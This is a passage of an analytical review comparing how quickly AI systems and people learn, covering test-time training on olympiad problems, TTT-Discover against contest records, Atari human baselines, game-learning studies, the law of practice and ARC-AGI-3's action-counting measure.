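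Before the contest, Harmonic found that this training let Aristotle solve difficult problems that it could not solve without the training on the same search budget. This is a better control than AlphaProof's benchmark, although Harmonic gives no figures and the search budget may not include the retraining. During the contest, the training also sped up work on the lemmas. As with AlphaProof, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a language model with programming tools proposed answers where a problem asked for one. Harmonic doesn't say in the main text of its report how long any of this took, so Aristotle's result is not evidence that a machine that trains on each problem had matched contestants' speed.

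### Perfect scores in 2026

Seven of the 666 contestants scored 42 in 2026, and so did two Chinese AI systems under official grading. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. It doesn't say how long, but the limit was probably the 4.5 hours per session that NVIDIA, another official entrant, worked under. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), Xiaohongshu said the rules also banned hints, edits and any human choice between several solutions.

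Neither company had published how much computing its system used or how many attempts it made. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) is the best available description of Xiaohongshu's entry. A version of the model worked inside purpose-built software that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to check and improve them. All of this could be done without changing the model's weights, but the company had not released its promised technical report by mid-August, so test-time training remains possible.

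Other models did as well outside the official process. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. AI agents graded those solutions, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems in both of the agent programs tested. One of these, AutoFyn, also raised the score of a weaker model, GLM 5.2, from 20.7 to 32.0, past the gold threshold of 29, without changing the model itself. By 2026, a model could perform at the level of the best contestants without changing its weights.

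NVIDIA's entry scored lower, but its developers disclosed far more about it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of them trained further on proofs before the contest. For each problem, these models wrote 384 proof attempts in the first round. Two of the models then each judged every attempt eight times, and the system revised the most promising attempts in later rounds. The weights stayed fixed throughout, and the system used no proof checker, tools or internet access. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

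All of its submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes of the start of a session, so it took less time than the students. But it had used about 1,464 GPU-hours by then (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), so at least 400 chips were working in parallel. The whole run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 800 per problem. AlphaProof's smaller budget for test-time training on the benchmarks was 50 TPU days, or 1,200 TPU-hours, per problem. The chips are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the apparent saving in time may have come from running more work in parallel. A contestant can't do this, so a shared time limit equalises only the elapsed time.

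Moshkov and colleagues also let the system run past the deadline, the experiment Gowers had imagined for the students. After 8 hours and 25 minutes of searching on Problem 6, it found a better solution, which independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven. That solution would have raised the total from 30 to 33. The extra time did not improve the result on Problem 3.

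## Contest records: a model trained on one problem against the best human entry

A single outstanding entry sets a record, so a record is a much harder baseline to pass than the gold threshold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which 58 students reached in 2024. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used records as the baseline for TTT-Discover, their method of training a model on a single problem. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, and spent about $500 on computing per run. Their results beat the best human entry on most of the problems they tried.

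### Training for one good solution

The 512 attempts in each of the 50 training steps come in eight groups of 64, and each group starts from one earlier solution.

Suppose the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds. A model that always matches it has a better average than a model that usually fails but once gets down to 1,900, yet only the erratic model has found something new. This is why TTT-Discover maximises log E[exp(βR)], as described earlier, instead of the average score. Here E averages over attempts from the same starting solution, and a larger β lets the best attempts dominate more. Each attempt enters the update with the weight

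w = exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)]

Training makes attempts with w above 1 more likely and attempts with w below 1 less likely. If three attempts score 1, 2 and 3, a rule based on the average score would make the middle one neither more nor less likely. With β = 2, the weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so training makes the best attempt more likely and the other two less likely.

No single β worked well throughout a run. A large value made early training unstable, and a small one had little effect later, when improvements became rare. The method therefore recalculates β for each group, raising it until the weights are about as concentrated as they would be if only half the attempts counted, all equally.

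To choose a starting solution s, TTT-Discover ranks the stored solutions by

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score among attempts that started from s, or the score of s itself if the run has not built on it yet. P(s) is higher for better solutions, n(s) is the number of times the run has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of times it has built on any solution, and c is a constant. The second term favors good solutions that the run has rarely built on. Starting from earlier work also lets the model develop a solution too complex to write in one attempt.

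### Results against the best human entries

| Task | Best human | Frozen model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
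| MLA kernel on an MI300X chip, first of three machines (microseconds) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest ahc039 (points) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest ahc058 (points) | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

Paul Erdős posed the overlap problem in 1955. It involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups and counting, for each number k, the pairs with one number from each group that differ by k. Erdős asked how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n, when n is large. Before the recent AI results, mathematicians knew that the answer lay between 0.379005 and 0.380927. TTT-Discover lowered the upper limit to 0.380876, narrowing that range by a little under 3%. The proof is an explicit function, which anyone can evaluate to check the new limit.

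The two autocorrelation problems also involve finding functions that tighten a mathematical bound. On the second, TTT-Discover beat the best human result but not the 0.9610 reached earlier by Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve.

Kernels are small programs that run on graphics chips. GPU MODE, an online community of kernel programmers, holds competitions to write the fastest one for a given job. One competition was for TriMul, an operation in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. TTT-Discover's kernel took 15% less time than the best human entry on an H100 and less than half the time on an older A100, although training had used only H100 timings. The organisers judged the kernel's strategy to be similar to that of the best human solutions but better executed. They also warned that its use of low-precision numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause trouble in full-scale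 use.

TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry on the MLA kernel, which is part of DeepSeek's language models. Its version was between 0.2% and 1% slower on the three machines used for timing, a difference within measurement error. One handicap was that the model had trained on a different chip, because cloud providers did not offer enough MI300X chips.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, sets optimisation problems whose best answers are impractical to compute. In ahc039, programs draw a closed net on a map to catch some fish and avoid others. In ahc058, they schedule upgrades to machines that produce apples. TTT-Discover would have won ahc039 by 0.01% and ahc058 by 0.09%.

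### What weight updates added

On the Erdős problem, the frozen model beat the human record by making 25,600 independent attempts. Sampling alone therefore accounts for about two fifths of TTT-Discover's improvement over the record. On TriMul, the same control produced a slower entry than the fifth-best human, and on ahc058 it scored 9% below the winner.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested further versions on TriMul, each with the same number of attempts, to separate the effect of updating weights from the effect of reusing earlier solutions. The times below come from their own timing system and differ slightly from the official ones.

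| What training rewarded | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best kernel on an H100 (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 5,352 |
| The best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| The average attempt | Yes | 1,986 |
| The best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

A frozen model with reuse cut the time by more than half, which would have beaten the second-best human entry of 2,368 microseconds. Training achieved almost nothing without reuse, but adding it to reuse cut the time by another 42%. This moved the result from second place to first, past the record of 1,371 microseconds, though only with the objective that favours the best attempts. Each version appears to have been run only once.

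*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) criticises TTT-Discover for lacking a Best-of-N comparison with equal computing. Both methods made the same number of attempts, but training takes extra computing. Measurements by Liu, Chen and colleagues in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) suggest how much. With a model of 8 billion parameters, TTT-Discover needed about six times as much computing as a frozen version with the same search procedure and added notes. With equal computing, the frozen model could therefore have made several times as many attempts. That might have narrowed the gap on the Erdős problem, but it probably would not have closed the gap on TriMul, where independent attempts were more than four times too slow.

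Liu and colleagues also challenge the need for weight updates. In their system, a frozen model periodically writes notes on practical lessons and successful ideas from its attempts, then uses them in later attempts. With gpt-oss-120b, the system lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380862, better than TTT-Discover's 0.380876, and it outperformed TTT-Discover on all five mathematical problems they tested. When they combined notes with weight updates in the smaller model, results on two problems were worse than with notes alone.

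The margins are small, however, and Liu and colleagues took the scores with training from the original papers instead of rerunning the experiments. On the Erdős problem, their frozen model with reuse but no notes scored 0.380945. Yuksekgonul and colleagues got a slightly better score, 0.380906, from the same model with independent attempts, although reuse ought to help. Differences of this size may be mostly luck.

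*HarnessTTT* (2026) trains one model to write the software that directs a second, frozen model. With equal numbers of attempts, updating the first model's weights gave better results sooner than updating only its context. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) likewise trains a small model to suggest high-level changes, without training the larger model that writes the solutions. If methods like these work well, it will be hard to say whether "the model" trained on the task, because only one of the two models did.

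### Repeated runs and CURIO

The best of several runs is enough to claim a record, because a method has to beat the previous record only once. Measuring how reliably it can do so takes repeated runs.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) combined reuse and reinforcement learning a few months before TTT-Discover, and ran each main experiment three times. On a third autocorrelation problem, where lower is better, its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1.521 after 65 training steps, compared with 1.549 after 100 steps without training. Training also gave better averages on the other three problems in the main comparison. But an untrained run on the first autocorrelation problem reached 1.5068, which beat the human record of 1.5097. That run started from a program and a prompt supplied by AlphaEvolve's developers.

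Training that rewards only the best attempts can abandon a promising direction before it produces good results. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by adding a curiosity bonus. A small extra network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change as it writes. When the model departs from its most likely next word and the resulting change is hard to predict, that choice receives extra reward. The bonus shrinks during the run.

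At each of three model sizes, CURIO's average score over three runs beat that of a matched version of TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical problems and tied on the sixth. The largest gain was on filling a 29-by-29 grid with plus and minus ones, where a 235-billion-parameter model scored 0.928 with CURIO and 0.785 with TTT-Discover (higher is better). Feng and colleagues caution that differences in averages alone do not establish statistical significance, and their results tables omit the spread between runs.

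Those tables also have no human scores, but their Erdős results can be compared with the human record of 0.380927. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the three-run average was 0.381091 for best-of-25,600, 0.380995 for TTT-Discover and 0.380932 for CURIO, all higher, and therefore worse, than the record. With the 235-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover and CURIO both beat the record. The smaller model therefore does not reliably match the best human result on this problem with any of the three methods.

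### The best of how many people?

A contest record depends on how many people entered, just as a Best-of-N score depends on the number of samples. If scores followed a bell curve and entrants were independent, the best of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average entrant, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

According to the company Sakana AI, 804 people took part in ahc058, which lasted four hours, so together they could have spent up to about 3,200 hours on the problem. Contests in the series last from four hours to two weeks and draw about 1,000 programmers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't say how long ahc039 or the kernel competitions lasted, or how many people entered them. The competition that included the MLA kernel had prizes totalling $100,000 and allowed teams of three, according to GPU MODE's *News and Announcements*.

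Unlike the first-time participants in the ARC studies, many entrants had practised on earlier contests, and some work in the field. They could also revise their entries. One 2024 AtCoder contest allowed resubmission every five minutes without penalty, and *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from AtCoder contests, describes participants in the long ones refining their programs for weeks. However, some entrants were beginners. Suiche (2025), in *Optimizing AlphaFold's Triangle Multiplicative Update*, describes learning to program graphics chips on the TriMul task. Beginners hardly affect the record, so the number of entrants overstates how many people were competing for it.

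Whether an AI system beats the best human can also depend on one contestant. The top two human scores in ahc039 were 566,997 and 557,212. ShinkaEvolve, another AI system, which uses frozen models, scored 558,026. Without the winner's entry, ShinkaEvolve would also have beaten the best human, and by a wider margin than TTT-Discover's over the actual winner.

How much effort people have already put into a problem also matters. GPU MODE chose TriMul partly because experts at the leading AI companies had already heavily optimised many of the more obvious kernels. On the H100, the best human TriMul kernel took 1,371 microseconds and the next best took 2,368, which suggests that most entrants had left a lot of room for improvement. The top two MLA entries were within about 1% of each other. This may be why TTT-Discover clearly beat the best human entry on TriMul but only matched it on MLA, though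 the change of chip could also explain the difference.

A record is not the limit of human ability either. Sakana AI reports that Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AtCoder series, sometimes scores higher when testing problems before a contest than the best participant does during it. In published mathematics, people may not agree on what the record is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give 0.9015 as the best human result on the second autocorrelation problem, while Wang and colleagues give 0.9414. TTT-Discover beats both figures, but the frozen model's 0.9344 beats only the lower one.

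### Entering after the contest

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover on all the kernel and AtCoder problems after the competitions had ended. This gave them several advantages over contestants.

The run on ahc039 began from a program that would have placed fifth, with about 97% of the winner's score. An AI agent, not a person, had written the program's original version. The $500 does not include the cost of producing that program. The run on ahc058 is the stronger result because it started from scratch.

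The reward during training on ahc039 also reflected where an attempt would have placed among the contest's final scores, which nobody could have known during the contest. For ahc058, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a different learning rate worked slightly better, so the reported result probably took more than one run.

After training, the researchers submitted their three highest-scoring programs to AtCoder's official tests. Under AtCoder's published rules for a later contest, only a participant's last valid submission goes through the final tests. If the reported ahc039 score is the best of the three, that selection alone could account for a 65-point lead.

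Time is another difference. Liu and colleagues found that a TTT-Discover run with the 8-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours, not counting the time to test its programs. That is too long for ahc058, which lasted four hours. More chips might have shortened the run, but nobody has shown that TTT-Discover could win a live contest.

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won ahc058 live without weight updates. It called two frozen commercial models about 4,800 times, summarised what it learned from its attempts and used the summaries in later ones. The run cost about $1,300. TTT-Discover later scored only 0.005% higher. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, thought people still reasoned more accurately about part of it, but said the agent's huge number of trials was an advantage humans do not have.

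ALE-Agent had entered earlier contests without winning, and its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among active users, so its ahc058 result alone would overstate how well it usually performs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose TTT-Discover's two AtCoder contests because AI systems had already done well in them, so those results may also overstate its usual performance.

### What a record says about learning speed

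The model's preparation hardly matters for a claim about the solution itself. A kernel that runs in 1,161 microseconds is faster than one that runs in 1,371, however many attempts it took to write. Beating a record therefore shows that the whole process, including the training, the scoring program and the researchers' choices, can produce a better solution than people had produced.

Comparing the model's result with the best human entry does not show that the model learns faster than people. TTT-Discover had 25,600 scored attempts. A contestant limited to one submission every five minutes could make fewer than 50 in four hours, although contestants can also test programs on their own computers as often as they like. The best contestants probably improved much faster per attempt. It is unclear whether they or the model improved faster per hour or per dollar, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues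 show how the model's scores rose during training but compare them only with people's final results.

Sakana AI's account of ahc058 comes closest to showing the learning curves of an AI and a human side by side. ALE-Agent submitted nothing for two hours, then went straight into first place. It briefly lost the lead to yosupo, the eventual runner-up, and regained it about half an hour after its first submission. The agent and the best human contestant progressed at a similar pace in elapsed time, though the agent's weights never changed. It is not known how much further the contestants would have got with more time. The RE-Bench experiments, covered below, vary working time directly.

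Learning speed also depends on what carries over from earlier problems. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to pack circles into a square, then froze its weights and gave it different problems. On average it did better than the original model, and it often matched copies trained on the new problems. Some of what it learned from packing circles was evidently a general skill at improving programs, which contestants also carry from one contest to the next.

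## Atari and Twenty Questions: human learning curves beside machine ones

Researchers comparing how fast people and machines learn need scores from both at several points during practice. Games are convenient for this because players can start again as often as necessary and get a score every time. The best-known comparison began with one person's scores, which became the standard human level on dozens of Atari video games.

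### One tester and two hours per game

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called the deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network receives the pixels of four recent frames and estimates how many points each possible action will eventually bring. Training changes its weights to reduce the squared error

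(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Each estimate moves toward the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation.

All 49 games used the same design, but each had its own network, which started from random weights. Each network therefore learned only from the game it would be scored on.

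That practice lasted 50 million frames, which Mnih and colleagues equate to about 38 days of play. The two figures agree only because the network chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, so its 50 million choices covered 200 million frames, or about 926 hours at 60 frames per second.

The human scores came from a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The tester played without sound, as the network did, and could not pause or save. The human score for each game is the average over those episodes. It reflects practice, unlike the first-run scores on ARC, but the network had over 460 times as much practice.

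To combine games with very different scoring, researchers use the human-normalised score:

100 × (machine − random play) / (human − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the human reference, one person's average score after two hours of practice, gets 100%. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more as human-level, which DQN reached on 29 of the 49 games.

### What novices learn in 15 minutes

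In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded the early part of the human learning curve. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of four games they had never played. Participants were told which keys to use but had to work out the rest, and they played for at least 15 minutes. Frostbite had 71 players, and the other three games had 18 or 19 each.

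People beat random play within a minute. Within a few minutes, they passed the scores that an improved version of DQN had reached after 46 and 115 hours. On three of the four games, they reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes.

That last result probably overstates how well the novices played. Each point on their curves is a participant's highest score so far, whereas the tester's level is an average over about 20 episodes. One lucky episode can raise a highest score, and later bad ones can't lower it. The novices' typical play may still have been well below the tester's. Tsividis and colleagues also chose the games non-randomly, taking two on which people beat the network's final score and two on which they did not.

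The researchers also acknowledge that comparing hours is unfair to the network, which has to learn to see from scratch. But knowing how real objects behave seems to have given people little help. A separate group played a version of Frostbite in which the birds and fish were blurred into generic blobs. Their average score in the first episode was 417, compared with 356 on the normal version, a difference well within chance.

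Learning about the game before playing greatly raised people's first-episode scores. Those who read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848, and those who watched a video of a competent player averaged 1,144. Reading or watching helped about as much as five minutes of play. A first-run baseline can therefore change several-fold depending on what participants learn beforehand, even if none of them has practised.

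*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) extended the comparison to 90 simple games and counted steps of play. In one game, the median person solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. A DQN-type network won the first level as quickly as people did, but needed 250,000 steps to solve the first two and did not solve the others within a million. EMPA, a program that builds an explicit theory of how a game works and plans with it, learned about as fast as people. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90 games. Slow learning was therefore a weakness of the networks of that time, but not necessarily of other kinds of program.

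### Two hours for the machine as well

The Atari 100k benchmark limits the machine's practice to 100,000 actions on each of 26 games. At one action per four frames, that is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as roughly equal to the two hours that Mnih and colleagues gave their tester.

Some systems soon did well under this limit. EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. Its mean human-normalised score across the 26 games was about 190%, and its median was above 100%. A few games with very high scores pull up the mean, so the median is a better guide to a typical game.

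Not every method was as quick. *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (2022) gives one algorithm's scores at five points during training:

| Actions taken | Approximate hours of play | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 31% | 37% |
| 250,000 | 4.6 | 40% | 49% |
| 500,000 | 9.3 | 47% | 67% |
| 750,000 | 13.9 | 61% | 73% |
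| 1,000,000 | 18.5 | 61% | 83% |

The human score is 100% in every row because each game has a single fixed human reference score. The table doesn't show how the algorithm would compare with a person who had also played for 18.5 hours.

Atari 100k matches machines to people on hours of play, but not on computing or preparation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that its system, EMERALD, took 17 hours on one graphics card to complete its two hours of Breakout. Two rival systems took 27 and 75 hours. All three learn a simulation of the game and practise inside it, and the benchmark doesn't count that practice. People may also rehearse a game in their heads, but surely not on that scale.

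The limit also excludes the play that developers use to choose a system's settings. The 2022 algorithm's developers tuned its settings on the same 26 games, and Mnih and colleagues had earlier chosen DQN's settings through an informal search on five games. The human tester has advantages too, since the network must learn to interpret the screen from scratch and the tester had probably played other video games.

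Developers still use fixed human scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists one for each of the 26 games and credits them to Mnih and colleagues. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) credits them to a different 2015 paper, and *GDI* (2021) traces the baseline to a 2013 paper. After a decade of copying, readers can easily lose track of how much practice a reference score represents.

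### Eight people and Twenty Questions

Language models start with a lot of general knowledge, so they resemble adult players more closely than untrained networks do. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on repeated games of Twenty Questions. The player sees a list of 157 words, such as "banana" and "trombone", and has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify the secret one. The list stays the same from game to game, so a player can learn which questions divide it well.

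The score depends on how early the player names the word. In the standard form of the measure, naming it on question r earns

1 / log₂(r + 1)

and failing earns nothing. Halving the list each time leaves one word after seven or eight questions. A player who then names it on the ninth earns 0.30.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 learned by writing strategies from past games into their prompts, while their weights stayed fixed. After five games, their scores rose by 4–6%. Claude's went from 0.264 to 0.281, roughly the difference between finding the word on question 13 and on question 11. GPT-4o gained about twice as much from a human-written strategy as from its own, so it was better at following a good strategy than at devising one.

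Across 50 games, more experience did not reliably help the models. Claude kept outperforming a version of itself without experience, but by a shrinking margin. GPT-4o gained little, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse after the first five games.

Wang and colleagues then recruited eight undergraduate and PhD students, who played 20 games each for $10. By the end, all eight had a higher cumulative average than Claude, the best of the three models. Some approached the score of a player who always halves the list.

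All eight participants beat Claude, which supports the conclusion that most similar students would too. If only half of such students could beat it, the chance that all eight would do so is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. If we treat Claude's score as exact and the participants as a random sample of similar students, we can be 95% confident that at least 69% of such students would beat it. The result is little evidence about people in general, and eight learning curves are too few to estimate how much learning rates vary. It is also a poor guide to current models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024.

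Wang and colleagues conclude that people learn faster, which is harder to establish than a higher final average. The cumulative average after t games is

R(t) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ) / t

so it mixes a player's starting level with their improvement. Someone who scores 0.30 in every game has learned nothing, yet finishes ahead of someone who climbs steadily from 0.10 to 0.40 and averages 0.25. The researchers did observe clear improvement in people after a single game, which supports their conclusion, but the final averages alone would not.

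The study also does not show how weight updates would have affected the results. Wang and colleagues did not try test-time training because they had no access to the weights of the models they tested and knew of no effective method for tasks like these.

### Newer curves for people and models

Later studies have more participants and report improvement separately from the level reached. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) analysed 709 games by 32 people with no recent experience of the game they played. Each of the three games has a tempting but poor strategy. In a small version of Othello, for instance, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

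The researchers used search programs and other evaluators to judge individual moves, so they could see improvement even when a player kept losing. Ten of the 11 Othello players chose better moves in critical positions in their last three games than in their first three. All nine players of a game about trapping a cat got better at closing its escape routes. Four kinds of language-model agent learned from experience over 128 games, but they improved only intermittently and often lost their gains.

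Participants could stop whenever they liked, and Guo and colleagues excluded incomplete sessions. If the people who were learning least tended to quit, the human curves look better than they should. The researchers call the human data an initial reference.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports a similar difference for groups. With feedback on which direction to move, human groups needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.34). Groups of language models improved less, by amounts that varied by model.

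*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests much more recent models, which come closer to people. It has 20 new text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work does not. Players get five attempts at each game, or ten at the five hardest. The models' weights stay fixed.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from first to last attempts | Slope per attempt |
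|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Top five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |

(Claude Code and OpenCode are the software through which the models played. The gain compares the first two or three attempts with the last two or three, and the slope comes from a straight line through all of them.)

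Li and colleagues emphasise that the top people reached a higher peak than any model. They suggest that people explored more. They also note that after a worse attempt, the top three people set a personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. But the same results would also support the opposite conclusion, since Claude Opus 5 had a higher average and a larger gain than the top people.

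The results also depend heavily on which people are selected. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and "best person" means whoever had the highest peak in that game, possibly a different student each time. That score is well above the average student's, while each model's figure is an average over three trials. The top five students had a lower average peak than either Claude model, so the average student's peak must have been lower still.

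### The law of practice

Psychologists have long described the human side of these curves with the law of practice, which relates the time a task takes to the number of times a person has done it. Its classic form is a power law:

T(n) = a · n^(−b)

T(n) is the time on trial n, a is the time on the first trial, and b sets how quickly the person improves. With a = 100 seconds and b = 0.3, the person takes about 50 seconds on trial 10 and 25 seconds on trial 100. Every tenfold increase in practice halves the time, so the first nine repetitions save 50 seconds and the next ninety save only 25.

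The main alternative is an exponential curve, which Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued for in 2000. In one version,

T(n) = c + d · e^(−k(n − 1))

where c is a floor that the person approaches, d is the total time that practice can save, and k is the learning rate. Each trial removes a constant fraction of the time still to be saved, so improvement effectively ends once the person is near the floor. Under a power law, it continues indefinitely but ever more slowly.

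According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), the early evidence for the power law was an artefact of averaging, because exponential curves fit individual people better. When some people level off quickly and others slowly, their average keeps falling slowly long after the fast learners have stopped improving, which looks like a power law. The paper favours a delayed exponential, in which rapid improvement may not begin immediately.

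A few measurements cannot settle which curve is right. With c = 25, d = 75 and k = 0.122, the exponential curve agrees with the power law above on trials 1, 10 and 100:

| Trial | Power law (seconds) | Exponential (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 36 | 27 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 25 |

Someone who measured only the three trials on which they agree could be wrong by a factor of two about trial 1,000. H-ARC, with its three attempts per puzzle, is an even weaker basis for predicting what people could do with long practice. The law also describes time taken, and game scores need not follow the same curve, because a player may discover a new strategy and suddenly score much higher.

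### One human score from a moving curve

The retest effect alone can shift a human baseline. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, with 134,436 participants, and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, between the figures given earlier for alternate and identical tests. A gain of this size would move an average person to about the 60th percentile of first-time test takers.

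A machine that scores just above people's first-time average could therefore fall below the same people's second-time average. More practice can make the reversal much larger. Suppose a machine always takes 40 seconds on the task in the power-law example. It is two and a half times as fast as the person on trial 1 and still faster on trial 10, but the person overtakes it on trial 22. So whether the machine is faster than a human depends on which of the person's trials we compare it with. Comparing the two at a matched budget, discussed later, at least makes that choice explicit.

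In the Atari game Amidar, Google DeepMind's Agent57 scored 29,660, about 17 times the usual human reference score of 1,719.5. It had trained on 100 billion frames, equivalent to about 53 years of continuous play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also compares Agent57 with the human world record. On that scale it gets only 28%, which implies a record of about 104,000, or about 60 times the usual reference score. *GDI* argues that claims of superhuman performance based on the usual human baseline are misleading.

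## ARC-AGI-3 games: counting actions instead of hours

The Atari comparisons measured each side's score after some length of time playing. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, instead counts the actions a player needs to complete a level of an unfamiliar game. This approach follows from a definition of intelligence that François Chollet proposed in 2019, when he also introduced the first ARC puzzles.

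### Chollet's definition

Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skill. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and the weights for their importance, his formula is

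intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the system could not simply carry over from its training. Chollet measures this, the priors and the experience by the length of computer programs. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program S that does the task well enough, and H(S | X) the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X. The priors are then

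P = (H(S) − H(S | system at the start)) / H(S)

which is 0 for a system that starts with nothing useful and 1 for one that already contains the solution. Each new piece of data d adds

(H(S | system) − H(S | system, d)) / H(S)

to the experience.

Only new and relevant information counts as experience. If a learner gets everything it needs from ten examples, the next ninety don't count, but all hundred count for a slower learner that needs them. No algorithm can compute these program lengths in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores.

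Test-time training is legitimate under this definition. Chollet distinguishes the learning system from the "skill program" it produces, such as a training algorithm from the game-playing network it trains. He wants to measure the training. Computing doesn't appear in the formula either, though Chollet mentions that others might add it, along with time, energy and risk. The altered puzzles that Akyürek and colleagues trained their model on would count as little experience, because they added almost nothing new. The model's earlier fine-tuning on similar puzzles would count as prior knowledge.

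Chollet considers a comparison between a person and a machine fair only if both face the same range of tasks, start with similar prior knowledge and can reach the same fixed level of skill. He then counts whichever reaches that level with less experience as more intelligent.

### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game ls20, for example, players have to discover that they are moving through a map to deliver a symbol, which must first go through several transformations. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 hidden for scoring.

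An action is any move the player submits to the game, so a model's reasoning and tool calls don't count. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a player also spends time, computing and data and takes risks, but it deliberately uses the number of actions as a proxy for all of them. The number of actions is a fairly good proxy for data and risk, because each action brings one new observation and one chance to fail, but a bad one for time and computing, because a model can think for an hour before it makes a move.

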